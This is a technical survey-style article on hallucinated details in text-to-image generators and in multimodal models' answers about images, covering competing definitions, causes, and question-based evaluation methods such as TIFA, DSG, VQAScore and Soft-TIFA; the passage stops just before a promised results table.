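# Hallucinated details in generated images and in answers about images: definitions, benchmarks and remedies in fine-tuning data and model structure

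## Image generators, image question answering, and where each goes wrong

A text-to-image model, or image generator, produces a picture from a written prompt. A multimodal model is a language model that also takes images as input. One of its uses is visual question answering (VQA), which is answering a written question about an image. An image generator may omit something the user requested or add something unrequested. A multimodal model may report two lamps in a room that has three, which is the opening example in *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* by Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024).

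Researchers call both kinds of mistake hallucination, though they disagree about what the word covers. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022), computer vision researchers first used the word for useful invention, such as adding plausible detail when a program enlarges a coarse picture, and only later for errors.

### How a text-to-image model works

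A network called a text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning in context. A small adapter then resizes the vectors to fit the network that draws the picture. Early generators took their text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. Newer ones often use a whole language model or multimodal model. For example, Qwen-Image-2.0, from Alibaba's model developer Qwen (2026), uses the multimodal model Qwen3-VL.

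Image generators work in different ways, but most leading systems are diffusion transformers trained with a method called flow matching, according to *i1* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), which describes an open image generator from Princeton. A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it in steps until a picture remains. To save computation, it usually works on a compressed version of the picture, called the latent, and a separate decoder turns the finished latent into pixels.

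Flow matching is a close relative of the original diffusion recipe, and its arithmetic is simple. During training, a program takes the latent of a real picture, x₀, and mixes it with random noise, ε:

x_σ = (1 − σ)·x₀ + σ·ε

The noise level σ runs from 0 (the clean picture) to 1 (pure noise). The network receives the mixture, the noise level and the prompt's vectors, and learns to predict ε − x₀, the direction from the picture to the noise. To generate a new picture, the model starts at σ = 1 and repeatedly predicts this direction and takes a small step the opposite way. Zeng and colleagues used 250 such steps in their controlled experiments. In *Image Generation Models*, a technical history of the field, Shirvani (2026) credits flow methods with stable training and good pictures in fewer steps.

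The prompt influences every step. In some designs, the drawing network receives the prompt's vectors through cross-attention layers; in others, the text and image tokens sit in one sequence and influence one another directly. In both, a number in the prompt only influences the network's predictions, and no step counts the objects. The overall layout forms early, while the latent is still mostly noise. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) puts this at noise levels of about 0.65 and above. If the layout has room for too few objects at that point, the remaining steps mostly add detail to the objects already there.

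Autoregressive generators instead represent a picture as a series of discrete tokens and predict these in sequence, as a language model predicts words. Visual autoregressive models do this scale by scale, from a coarse version of the whole picture to a fine one. Qiao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) studied one such model, Infinity, in *InfiHall-Bench* and found that a wrong layout at a coarse scale tends to survive because the finer scales add detail to it but rarely correct it. OpenAI's GPT Image is autoregressive, according to *LogicVal* (2026). Google has not published enough about Gemini's image generation to classify it.

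All these models learn from captioned images, and multimodal models increasingly write the captions. Zeng and colleagues used a version of Qwen3-VL to write one long caption for each of 168 million images. Any wrong count in a caption becomes part of what the generator learns.

### How a multimodal model answers a question

Most multimodal models have three parts: a vision encoder, a connector and a language model. The vision encoder cuts the image into small patches and turns them into vectors. The connector, usually a small network, converts those vectors into the form the language model uses for words. In Qwen3-VL, the connector also merges each two-by-two block of features into one visual token (Qwen, 2025). The visual tokens then enter the language model's context like any other token, as *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains for the preceding Qwen model.

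The language model then writes its answer one token at a time. Each token depends on the visual tokens, the question, the answer so far, and what the model learned from text before it was connected to a vision encoder. To join the parts, Qwen first trained only the connector on about 67 billion tokens of captioned images and similar material, keeping the vision encoder and language model frozen. It then trained all three together on about a trillion tokens of plain text and image material, including visual question answering.

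This arrangement does not force the model to base its answer on the image. If the question and the language model's learned tendencies already make one answer very likely, the visual tokens have to outweigh them to change it.

### Fine-tuning and LoRA

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. An image generator might be fine-tuned on pictures with unusually accurate captions, and a multimodal model on questions about images paired with correct answers. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the model, which takes a lot of memory and can damage abilities the model already had.

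LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a cheaper method. It leaves the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices. *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026) gives the standard formula. For a weight matrix W₀ with m rows and n columns, the adapted matrix is

W = W₀ + α̃·B·A

where B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and α̃ is a scaling factor. The rank r is much smaller than m or n. If m and n are both 4,096 and r is 16, the original matrix holds about 16.8 million numbers and the two added matrices hold about 131,000, less than one per cent as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly as before until training begins to change it. LoRA often falls short of full fine-tuning on the new task, but it also tends to make the model forget less of what it knew.

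### Four brown monkeys

Suppose someone types the prompt "four brown monkeys" into an image generator, and it returns a picture of three brown monkeys at sunset. They then ask a multimodal model how many monkeys the picture shows, and it answers "four".

The missing monkey is a prompt violation because the picture fails to show something the prompt states. The sunset is an unrequested addition, which only some researchers would count as a hallucination. The answer "four" is a hallucinated answer because it is false of the image, even though it agrees with the prompt. Anyone who relied on that answer to check the picture would wrongly conclude that the generator had followed the prompt.

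The miscount comes from a real example in which Li and colleagues found that this prompt produced three monkeys. In their example, the multimodal model reviewing the picture noticed the mistake and rewrote the prompt to insist on four, but it also put the monkeys on a mossy log in golden sunset light. The sunset was added in the rewritten prompt and was not in the original picture, but such additions can also appear in generated images. When the researchers told the reviewing model to favour sunsets and used two existing methods to train generators on its rewrites, sunset light appeared in over 82% of test images. The answer "four" is hypothetical, but similar errors are fairly common.

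### Each kind of model as a test of the other

Question answering is the usual way to find errors in generated images. Human inspection is slow and expensive when a benchmark has hundreds of prompts and dozens of generators to compare. Instead, a multimodal model, called the judge, receives each image with questions based on the prompt, such as whether there are monkeys, whether they are brown and whether there are four of them. Some benchmarks have the judge score images instead. Qiao and colleagues give the judge the image, the prompt and a list of the skills the prompt tests, and it returns a score from 0 to 10 for each skill.

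A score of this kind depends on the judge as well as the generator. If the prompt asks for four monkeys and the generator draws three, a judge that miscounts them as four will pass a wrong picture. A correct picture can also lose marks because the judge counts only three of the four monkeys. Yes-or-no questions add another risk. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) leaves them out of its test because multimodal models tend to answer "yes". A judge with this bias will tend to confirm whatever the prompt asked for.

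Image generators and the models that judge their images can both make mistakes with counting. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026), a benchmark of 801 very hard prompts, avoids asking the judge "are there eight blue caps" because the answer can often be wrong. Instead, it has a model draw a box around each cap, checks the boxes one at a time, and counts them with an ordinary program. Generators also struggle with quantities. Nano Banana Pro, the best dedicated image generator in the comparison, met every hard requirement in only 17.1% of the tasks on quantity and precision. Hidden errors are therefore most likely when the judge is asked a plain counting question.

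Image generators in turn supply test pictures for question answering. A good test needs pictures in which the obvious answer is wrong, such as a rabbit with four ears, and photographs like that are hard to find. Huang and colleagues had another reason to avoid existing photo collections, because a multimodal model may have been trained on them. They used DALL-E 3, an OpenAI image generator, to make new pictures of the kinds that seemed likely to cause mistakes. People then wrote the questions and reference answers and discarded any picture that allowed no clear answer. GPT-4V, a leading multimodal model at the time, correctly answered 74.5% of their questions about ordinary photographs and 38.3% of those about the generated pictures.

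When a test of image question answering uses generated pictures, the generator's errors can make the answer key wrong. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini to edit pictures of animals to give them an unusual number of legs. Two people checked every picture without knowing the number it was supposed to show, and 110 of 302 (36.4%) passed. About nine in ten passed when the edit changed an animal's colour or a traffic sign's shape. Some of the rejected pictures were blurred or ambiguous, so the failure rate does not measure miscounting alone. But if the researchers had used the requested number of legs as the correct answer without checking the pictures, they would have marked some accurate answers as hallucinations.

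### Two suspected causes of hallucinated answers

Researchers usually suspect one of two causes for hallucinated answers. One is that learned expectations override the picture. A model's training data contain strong regularities, such as peacocks having two legs. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can answer a question about how many legs an animal has either by recognising the animal and recalling the usual number or by finding the visible legs and counting them. Both methods give the same answer for an ordinary picture, so a correct answer doesn't show which one the model used. The methods should give different answers when the picture shows a peacock with three legs, and models often answer "2".

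Alzahrani and colleagues measured this across 16 multimodal models, using pairs of generated pictures that differed only in the number of some part, such as ears or wheels. The models' average accuracy was 91.6% on pictures with the usual number and 49.5% on pictures with an unusual number, where people scored 97.5%. About 77% of the models' errors on the unusual pictures gave exactly the usual number, a pattern one would not expect from random miscounting. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question hardly changed the results, so recognising the subject in the picture was apparently enough to bias the models towards the usual number.

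The other suspected cause is the visual features, the vectors that the vision encoder passes to the language model. If two overlapping monkeys produce nearly the same vectors as one monkey, the language model has little information for counting them. To find such losses, Huang and colleagues searched a photo collection for pairs of pictures that CLIP's vision encoder represents as nearly identical but a different encoder, DINOv2, represents as clearly different. A multimodal model that uses CLIP's encoder may be unable to tell such pictures apart, however good its language model is.

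*Beyond Language Priors* (2026) reports a more direct test, which compared vision encoders in LLaVA-1.5, a widely studied open multimodal model. Accuracy on POPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present in a picture, was 82.2% with a weaker encoder and 86.4% with a stronger one.

The two explanations can apply together. *ReactBench* (2026) summarises earlier research in which a strong language model overpowers a weaker vision encoder. A wrong answer alone is not enough to identify the cause. If a model says the three-legged peacock has two legs, the vectors may have represented the third leg clearly and the model still defaulted to the usual number, or they may never have represented it clearly, leaving the model only the usual number to rely on.

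## What counts as a hallucinated detail

If a generator draws three brown monkeys at sunset for the prompt "four brown monkeys", the missing monkey, the sunset, both or neither may count as hallucinations, depending on the definition. Two hallucination rates are therefore comparable only if both research groups counted the same things.

### Contradicting or omitting what the prompt states

Qiao and colleagues count as a hallucination any contradiction or omission of a requirement that the prompt states explicitly. Examples include a colour on the wrong object, a missing object or part, a wrong layout, and a requested action that nobody in the image performs. They deliberately left out prompts that depend on general knowledge or reasoning. If a generator gets an idiom wrong, the fault may lie in how it interpreted the phrase or in how it drew it, and the picture doesn't show which. An explicit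 requirement, such as a red cup to the left of a plate, leaves less room for doubt.

*Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models with Scene-Graph based Question-Answering Agent* (Qin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) also defines hallucination as inconsistency between image and prompt, and excludes factual errors. But it includes objects that the prompt never mentions, which it calls extraneous objects. Generators asked for a table, for example, usually add other objects such as chairs and cutlery.

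Qin and colleagues had raters score 12,000 images on a scale from 1 (off topic or unintelligible) to 7 (a perfect match). A picture with missing objects or wrong relationships gets 2 or 3 points, one with wrong attributes gets 4 or 5, and one whose only fault is an extra object gets 6. The researchers considered wrong attributes and extra objects more tolerable because these errors were more frequent, but frequency is weak evidence that users mind them less.

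Neither scheme gives much weight to counts. Qin and colleagues do not treat surplus objects of a requested type as extraneous, so showing six monkeys instead of four would not be that kind of error. Qiao and colleagues score five skills separately, but counting is not one of them, so the missing monkey would affect only the overall score or the score for the whole scene, if it affected either.

Omission can also be hard to establish. If a prompt asks for four monkeys and the image shows three, the fourth might be hidden behind the others. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) argue in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that a picture of "eight tall buildings" should use a viewpoint from which people can verify the number. By that standard, a completely hidden monkey would count as an omission.

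### Factual errors

*Evaluating Image Hallucination in Text-to-Image Generation with Question-Answering* (Lim, Choi and Shim, 2024) uses "hallucination" for images that fail to show factual information accurately, whether or not the prompt mentions that information. The paper argues that comparing the picture with the prompt is not enough, partly because prompts leave out facts that matter. Someone who requests a picture of a molecule may not list its hydrogen atoms, but a picture with the wrong number of them is still wrong.

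The other reason is that the same words fit many different pictures. For the prompt "Comb-pattern pottery BCE 8000", DALL-E 3 drew pottery with a comb-like pattern, which fits the prompt, but added small circles and other decorations that the historical pottery lacks.

This definition requires a source of facts outside the prompt, and Lim and colleagues chose science and history textbooks. They apply it only to prompts that are factually accurate, so a winged monkey is not an error if the user asked for one.

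Chen, Min and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Multimodal Hallucination Evaluation and Detection*, combine the two approaches. They call any inconsistency with the input a faithfulness hallucination and any inconsistency with established world knowledge a factuality hallucination. The same definition covers answers about images, where the input includes the image. They divide faithfulness errors into errors about objects (including their number), attributes, and the scene (including how objects relate to one another). The sunset conflicts with neither the prompt nor any known fact, so they would not count it as a hallucination.

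### Pictures that the training data could not contain

A statistical definition ignores the prompt altogether. Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, write q(x) for the probability density of the real data at a sample x. The hallucinations are the samples in the set

H_ε(q) = {x : q(x) < ε}

where ε is zero or vanishingly small. In other words, a hallucination is a picture that the process behind the training data would practically never produce.

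One experiment used small black-and-white images divided into three columns. The first column could contain a triangle, the second a square and the third a pentagon, each with probability one half, so no training image had two shapes of the same kind. A diffusion model trained on these images produced repeated shapes in about 5% of its output.

Their explanation is mode interpolation. Training data often form separate clusters, or modes, and the ideal denoising function changes abruptly between them. A neural network learns a smoother version of this function, so it can generate samples that fall between two clusters. In a simpler experiment with numbers instead of images, these samples disappeared when the researchers replaced the learned function with the exact one. For the shapes, the network interpolated in its internal representation rather than between pixels.

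The same may be true of hands. A model trained on 5,000 clear, uncluttered photographs of hands drew some with missing or extra fingers. This result is only suggestive because, unlike with the numbers, the researchers could not compare the learned function with an exact one.

The definition works best when someone knows q exactly, but nobody can calculate q for billions of photographs from the web. The definition also conflicts with the user's request in obvious cases. The winged monkey would probably count as a hallucination even if the prompt asked for it, and three ordinary monkeys would not, whatever number the prompt specified.

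### Additions beyond the prompt

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, would reserve the word for what the generator adds. In language models, they point out, hallucination broadly means content that comes from the model's prior knowledge or biases instead of the input. They therefore classify a missing or wrongly drawn request as an alignment error and define three kinds of hallucination:

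- **Objects.** The prompt P specifies a set of objects O = {o₁, …, oₙ}. If the image contains a non-empty set O′ with O′ ∩ O = ∅, then O′ is an object hallucination. An example is a bowl of apples that also contains oranges.
- **Attributes.** P contains an object o with no explicit attributes. Any attribute a′ in the image that P does not imply is an attribute hallucination. An example is "a doctor" who is consistently a man in a white coat.
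- **Relations.** P contains two objects, o₁ and o₂, with no explicit relation. Any relation r in the image that P does not entail is a relation hallucination. An example is "a man and a dog" drawn as a man walking a dog on a leash.

Kasaei and Rohban say that existing tests capture only a "lower bound" because they check whether the requested elements are present. A test for additions would supply an "upper bound" by checking what else the model adds. Both terms are metaphors, since the paper defines no score and calculates no bound. It is a position paper and reports no experiments.

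The gap described in this argument is real. Every picture of a male doctor fully satisfies the prompt "a doctor", so a generator that never draws a woman will get full marks on a test that checks only for a doctor.

### The monkeys under each definition

The definitions give these verdicts on the picture of three brown monkeys at sunset:

| Definition of hallucination | Three monkeys instead of four | Sunset |
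|---|---|---|
| Contradiction or omission of an explicit requirement (Qiao and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Inconsistency with the prompt, including extra objects (Qin and colleagues) | Yes | Mild, if the sun counts as an object |
| Conflict with the input or world knowledge (Chen and colleagues) | Yes | No |
| Addition beyond the prompt (Kasaei and Rohban) | No, an alignment error | Yes |
| Factual error (Lim and colleagues) | No | No |
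| Outside the training distribution (Aithal and colleagues) | No | No |

The last row assumes that the training data include scenes like this one, which is very likely for a generator trained on web images. More specific terms, such as "prompt violation" and "unrequested addition", avoid the dispute over the word "hallucination". A molecule drawn with the wrong number of atoms is a factual error.

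### Hallucinated answers

Hallucination is easier to define in answers about images because the image itself is the standard. Each test item in VHTest, a benchmark by Huang and colleagues, has an image, a question and a reference answer. A model hallucinates if its answer is factually wrong compared with the reference. Huang and colleagues distinguish eight modes of hallucination, of which five concern properties of individual objects and three concern group properties, which appear only across several objects.

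| Mode | Type of property | What the model gets wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Individual | Whether an object is in the image |
| Shape | Individual | The shape of an object |
| Colour | Individual | The colour of an object |
| Orientation | Individual | The direction an object faces |
| Text reading | Individual | At least one written character |
| Size | Group | Which objects are larger or smaller |
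| Position | Group | Where objects are in relation to one another |
| Counting | Group | The number of objects |

The existence mode has a formal condition. Let O be the set of objects in the image and O′ the set the model identifies. An existence hallucination occurs if

∃ o ∈ O such that o ∉ O′, or ∃ o′ ∈ O′ such that o′ ∉ O.

The first half covers missed objects and the second half covers invented ones, so together they are equivalent to O ≠ O′. Kasaei and Rohban's condition for generated images includes only the second half.

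In practice, the question limits what the answer has to include. Without that limit, the condition would make almost every short answer a hallucination, since few answers list everything in view. The question also determines how to class an error that fits more than one mode. A model that reports four monkeys in a picture of three has miscounted and also implied that an extra monkey exists. If the question was "how many?", this is a counting error.

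The annotation guidelines of *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark of human-written examples, use a wider definition that includes answers that are "more specific than it should be, given the provided image". Annotators should mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as a hallucination if the picture shows only a generic tropical beach, but accept "This is a street in Paris" if the Eiffel Tower is in the background. Under VHTest's definition, the answer about Thailand would be a hallucination only if it were false.

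### Why one picture rarely settles what counts as an addition

An image generator cannot draw a beach without choosing the colour of the sand, the weather and the viewpoint, whereas a model that answers in words can leave these out and write "a beach". This is a serious problem for Kasaei and Rohban's definition of attribute hallucination, under which every ordinary picture contains a hallucinated attribute. The prompt "a car" implies no particular colour, for example, so whatever colour the car is drawn in counts as hallucinated.

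Hutchinson and colleagues suggest ways a generator could keep a picture vague, such as blurring the background, turning a person away from the viewer or drawing a stick figure. These help avoid specifying particular details, such as a face, but a stick figure is itself a style that the prompt did not request.

The condition for relations has the same problem. Any two objects in a scene have some spatial relation, but "a man and a dog" does not entail that the dog is on the left.

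Extra objects are easier to avoid, but some are necessary. Hutchinson and colleagues give the example of "a monkey cutting a cake", which implies a cutting tool. Kasaei and Rohban's conditions for attributes and relations exempt whatever the prompt implies or entails, but their condition for objects has no explicit exemption. Read literally, it would count the monkey's knife as a hallucination, unless "specify" is taken to include what the prompt implies.

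With the exemption, the hard part is deciding what a prompt implies. A street probably implies a road surface, but it is less clear whether it implies pedestrians. Qin and colleagues asked raters to separate acceptable extra objects from disruptive ones, and they reached no consensus. The researchers concluded that they could analyse the issue only qualitatively.

They nevertheless reported F1 scores for their automatic method, which combine the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of real cases found. The method scored between 0.33 and 0.45 on extraneous objects, compared with 0.76 to 0.81 on omitted objects. If people disagree about which objects are extraneous, part of that gap may come from the labels rather than the method.

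### What a workable definition would need

As examples, Kasaei and Rohban describe a doctor who is "consistently" male and a wedding cake that is "always" white and tiered. These are claims about many pictures, but the formal conditions apply to one. A single picture of a male doctor is no evidence of bias, but 98 male doctors in 100 pictures might be. A workable definition would therefore judge single pictures only for extra objects, and would treat unrequested attributes and relations as tendencies of a generator, measured over repeated samples.

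Hutchinson and colleagues had proposed something similar in 2022 under the name "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out": when a prompt leaves something open, the system should return a varied set of pictures. Rassin, Slobodkin and colleagues (2024), in *GRADE*, developed a way to measure that variety. For each concept, such as a cookie, they wrote six prompts that leave its attributes open and generated 100 images from each. A multimodal model then answered questions such as "What is the shape of the cookie?", and the researchers calculated the normalised entropy of the answers:

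Ĥ = −Σ p(v)·log₂ p(v) / log₂ |V|

Here p(v) is the share of images with the value v, and |V| is the number of possible values. The score is 0 if every image has the same value and 1 if all values are equally common. If round and square were the only possible shapes and 98% of cookies were round, the score would be about 0.14. Rassin and colleagues call it a default behaviour when one value appears in at least 80% of images. The most varied of their 12 generators had an average score of 0.64.

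A low score is not enough to show bias, because most real cookies are round too. The definition also needs a reference distribution, which Kasaei and Rohban do not specify. Equal shares would be an odd standard for the shapes of cookies but easier to defend for the gender of doctors. Rassin and colleagues also compared three early Stable Diffusion models with their training images, using captions that left the attribute open. Entropy was 0.62 to 0.68 for the models and 0.64 or 0.65 for the training images. These models therefore added little bias relative to their training data, although both the models and the data were skewed relative to equal shares.

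It also matters whether the user can override the default. Teotia, Ross and colleagues (2025), in *DIMCIM*, compared what generators draw when the prompt leaves an attribute open with what they draw when it names one. An older Stable Diffusion model drew refrigerators in few colours by default but produced other colours on request. The comparison also revealed less obvious failures, in which an attribute, such as a refrigerator being closed, appeared with generic prompts but rarely when the prompt asked for it. The study excluded prompts about people, so its results do not cover the doctor example.

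A workable test for extra objects in a single picture must define which additions matter and how much. Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad (2026), in *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts*, had one model write a weighted list of criteria for each picture and another apply it. A picture gains points for meeting the prompt's requirements and loses points for faults such as invented objects, according to their severity. For a picture of a car-shaped mailbox by the generator FLUX.2, the requirements were worth 54 points. The picture gained 44 and lost 17 for faults, so its score was (44 − 17)/54, or 50%. Five of the lost points were for extraneous people, vehicles, signs, text, watermarks or logos.

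That list is easier to apply than a ban on everything unmentioned, but the weights still depend on a model's judgment. The verdicts can also conflict. The second model marked the address on the mailbox's sign as exactly right, then deducted six points for incomplete, illegible or garbled characters in it.

Finally, a workable definition has to distinguish mentioning something from requesting it. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a generator the prompt "The coach is as fierce as a tiger" and got a picture with a tiger on the team's emblem and banner. Because the prompt mentions a tiger, a check for unmentioned objects misses the addition, and a check for mentioned ones may count it as correct. The researchers call this over-realization, and it can also happen when the prompt negates something, places it in a character's thoughts or describes it as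 hidden from view.

To test whether mentioning an object causes it to appear, researchers replaced the word with a blank and counted how often the object still appeared. A similar control could help show whether a word in the prompt causes unrequested additions. For example, if sunsets are as common in a generator's pictures of dogs and bridges as in its pictures of monkeys, the word "monkeys" does not cause them.

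Their labelling also suggests that people can agree more often when the question is narrow. Two annotators judged whether and how one named object appeared, rather than looking for anything superfluous. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.68, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Even so, they gave incompatible labels to 588 of the 2,841 images, about one in five.

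## Checking a generated image by asking questions about it

To check a generated image with questions, a program splits the prompt into requirements and turns each one into an atomic question, which tests only that requirement. A judge then answers the questions from the image, and a formula combines the answers into a score.

### TIFA, the original procedure

The procedure dates from 2023, when Hu, Liu and colleagues published *TIFA*. It has five steps:

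1. The language model GPT-3 lists the elements of the prompt. For "a photo of three dogs", these are "photo", "three" and "dogs".
2. GPT-3 writes two questions about each element, with answer choices. The first should get the answer "yes" ("are there three dogs?"), and the second should get the element itself ("how many dogs are in the photo?").
3. Another language model, UnifiedQA, answers the questions from the prompt alone. A question stays only if both models agree on the answer.
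4. The judge, a visual question answering model called mPLUG, answers the remaining questions from the picture. A program matches each answer to the closest choice.
5. The score is the share of answers that match the expected ones.

With N questions, expected answers aᵢ and the judge's answers âᵢ, the formula is

score = (1/N) · Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

where 1[…] equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 if they don't.

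One of the paper's examples uses the prompt "A wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean". The filter kept ten questions. According to the judge, the dog was not standing, was not wet and was dry, so the picture scored 7/10. It lost two points for wetness and only one for standing, because the filter had removed the second question about standing. The weight of a requirement can therefore depend on which questions the filter keeps.

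To test the scores, Hu and colleagues had two people rate each of 800 generated images from 1 to 5. They compared the ratings with the automatic scores using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. The correlation was 0.60 for TIFA and 0.33 for CLIPScore, an older method that asks no questions and measures how similar CLIP's vectors for the prompt and the image are.

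People also answered 1,029 of the questions, and mPLUG's accuracy against their answers was 84.5%. Mistakes by mPLUG caused less than a quarter of its answers that counted against a picture. This fraction leaves out mistakes in the picture's favour, such as counting three monkeys as four.

### Making some questions depend on others

TIFA scores each question separately, so a picture can get credit for details of an object that isn't there. Suppose the prompt is "four brown monkeys" and the picture shows four brown dogs. The judge may correctly find no monkeys but still answer "yes" when asked whether the monkeys are brown and whether there are four of them. This picture would then score 2/3, the same as a picture of three brown monkeys.

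The Davidsonian Scene Graph (DSG) prevents this by linking the questions. All of them have yes-or-no answers, and a question counts as satisfied only if the judge answers "yes" to it and to every question it depends on, as Saxon, Jahara and colleagues explain in *Who Evaluates the Evaluations?* (2024). If yⱼ is 1 when the judge answers "yes" to question j and 0 otherwise, the score is

score = (1/N) · Σᵢ Πⱼ yⱼ

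where the product runs over question i and all the questions above it in the graph. In the example, the questions about colour and number both depend on the one about monkeys. The four brown dogs now score 0, and the three brown monkeys still score 2/3. The disadvantage is that one mistake can spread. If the judge fails to recognise the monkeys, the picture also loses the points for their colour and number.

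### When the questions are wrong

A badly written question can lower an image's score even when it is answered correctly. *Revisiting Text-to-Image Evaluation with Gecko* (Wiles, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four generators with the prompt "A bridge with no cars on it". People rating the pictures on a simple scale gave them between 0.87 and 1 out of 1, but DSG gave all four 0.25. DSG's question writer had mishandled the negation, asking whether there were cars instead of whether there were none. When people answered the questions in place of a model, the pictures still scored only 0.5 to 0.67.

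Wiles and colleagues identified three weaknesses in the usual procedure and proposed a remedy for each:

- The questions may miss part of the prompt. Their method first has a language model number the words that describe something visible, then write a question for each.
- The language model may invent requirements. A second model checks whether each question and its answer follow from the prompt, and the program discards those that don't.
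- A simple right-or-wrong count ignores how certain the judge was. Their formula uses the judge's score for the correct answer as a share of its scores for all the answers.

They added these changes to TIFA one at a time and measured the correlation with human ratings on a set of about 1,000 varied prompts. The correlation rose from 0.32 to 0.34 with better coverage, to 0.42 with the judge's uncertainty, and to 0.51 with the filter for invented questions. Since the judge was the same throughout, much of the original method's weakness came from other parts of the method.

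In Hu and colleagues' own check, people judged only 7 of 1,000 filtered questions unreasonable. But checking existing questions cannot reveal a requirement that no question covers.

### Using the probability of an answer

Before a multimodal model writes a word, it computes a probability for every word it could choose. A program can read these probabilities and give an uncertain "yes" less weight than a confident one.

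VQAScore does this with a single question. For a judge M, Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, give the formula as

score = P_M("Yes" | image, "Does this image show {prompt}? Answer in one word, Yes or No.")

VQAScore needs no question writer, but the judge has to weigh all the requirements at once, and the score doesn't show which one failed. A wrong picture can also score higher than a correct one. *FineGRAIN* (Hayes, Goldblum and colleagues, 2025) tested the prompt "A person hitting a hard drum that has sand on the drum". The blow should throw the sand into the air, and only one of five generated pictures showed this. VQAScore gave that picture 0.909 and two of the wrong ones 0.954 and 0.967.

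Soft-TIFA combines probabilities with atomic questions. Kamath and colleagues designed it for their GenEval 2 benchmark, which builds its prompts from templates. Matching templates write exactly one question for each requirement, so none goes missing. If pᵢ is the probability that the judge gives to the expected answer to question i, there are two versions of the score:

arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

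geometric mean = (p₁ · p₂ · … · p_N)^(1/N)

Take the prompt "four brown monkeys behind a bicycle". It has five requirements: the monkeys, their colour, their number, the bicycle and the position. Suppose a picture shows three monkeys but is otherwise right, and the judge gives the expected answer a probability of 0.95 for four of the questions and 0.10 for the number. Then

arithmetic mean = (4 × 0.95 + 0.10) / 5 = 0.78

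geometric mean = (0.95⁴ × 0.10)^(1/5) ≈ 0.61

Now suppose a second picture is foggy, and the judge gives every expected answer a probability of 0.78.

| Way of combining the answers | Three monkeys, otherwise right | Foggy picture |
|---|---|---|
| Share of right answers, as in TIFA | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Geometric mean | 0.61 | 0.78 |

With the arithmetic mean, a picture's score rises with each requirement it meets, and strong results on some requirements can offset a failure on another. The geometric mean favors pictures with no clear failure, so it is the better choice for someone who needs the whole picture to be right. The arithmetic mean is better for finding out how many details a generator usually gets right.

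The geometric mean is still lenient. It gives the picture with three monkeys a score of 0.61, even though the picture does not satisfy the prompt. A single failure also lowers the score less when the prompt has more requirements. With nine requirements at 0.95 and one at 0.10, the geometric mean is about 0.76. This may help explain why the geometric scores were higher than the human ones. People found that 31.0% of the pictures by Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image met every requirement, while its average geometric score was 44.6%. Its average arithmetic score was 82.8%, much closer to the 84.4% of individual requirements that people counted as met.

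Kamath and colleagues also measured how well each method separates right pictures from wrong ones. They used AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right picture scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. With the same judge, the geometric version of Soft-TIFA reached 94.5%, VQAScore 92.4% and TIFA 91.6%. The differences are small, and the prompts suit Soft-TIFA unusually well. Users' own prompts don't follow a template, so a language model would have to write the questions, with the risks that Wiles and colleagues describe.

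### Answering from a scene graph

The method of Qin and colleagues first converts the picture into a scene graph, a list of objects with their attributes and relations. A language model then answers the questions from this graph alone.

To build the graph, a detector called GroundedSAM finds the objects and a program crops the region around each one. A multimodal model, BLIP-2, then answers questions about each region's colour, shape and texture. The program works out spatial relations from the regions' coordinates, and BLIP-2 identifies other relations, such as one animal chasing another. Separately, a grammar parser splits the prompt into similar statements, which a language model uses to write the questions.

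People can inspect the graph to see why a picture lost points. But the language model works from the graph rather than the picture, so it misses anything the graph leaves out. In landscapes, the detector often missed important objects, possibly because it treated them as background. It also failed on some pictures generated from the prompt "a cucumber and a green banana", in which the generators had blended the two.

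The automatic scores correlated only weakly with human ratings. The best Pearson correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, was 0.26, so the automatic scores accounted for about 7% of the variation in the human ones. That result came from a version that used GPT-4 on only about a tenth of the 12,000 images, to save money. A version that used Gemini on all of them reached 0.23. Two alternative scoring methods also correlated weakly with human ratings. CLIPScore reached 0.14, and the method from an earlier benchmark, T2I-CompBench, reached 0.24.

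The graph helped somewhat. When the researchers used a written caption of the picture instead, the correlation was between 0.16 and 0.21. Captions often left out objects, attributes or relations that the questions covered.

### Comparing pictures made for the same prompt

A correlation with human ratings depends on which pictures the researchers include and how people rate them. To get a more objective test, Saxon and colleagues built T2IScoreScore, which uses error counts instead of ratings. For each of 165 prompts, they ordered 4 to 76 pictures by number of errors. One prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with some fruit. Some pictures lack the fruit, some have a blue shirt, and some have both errors.

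A good method should score a picture with two errors, such as a missing fruit and a shirt wrongly shown as blue, below a picture with only one of them. The test doesn't compare the two single-error pictures with each other, because which error is worse is a matter of opinion.

At the time, the question-based methods did not clearly beat CLIPScore on the hardest part of the test, which used errors that generators had made naturally. The first column below shows how well each method ordered the pictures by number of errors, and the second shows how clearly its scores separated groups of pictures that differed by one error. A perfect result is 100 in both.

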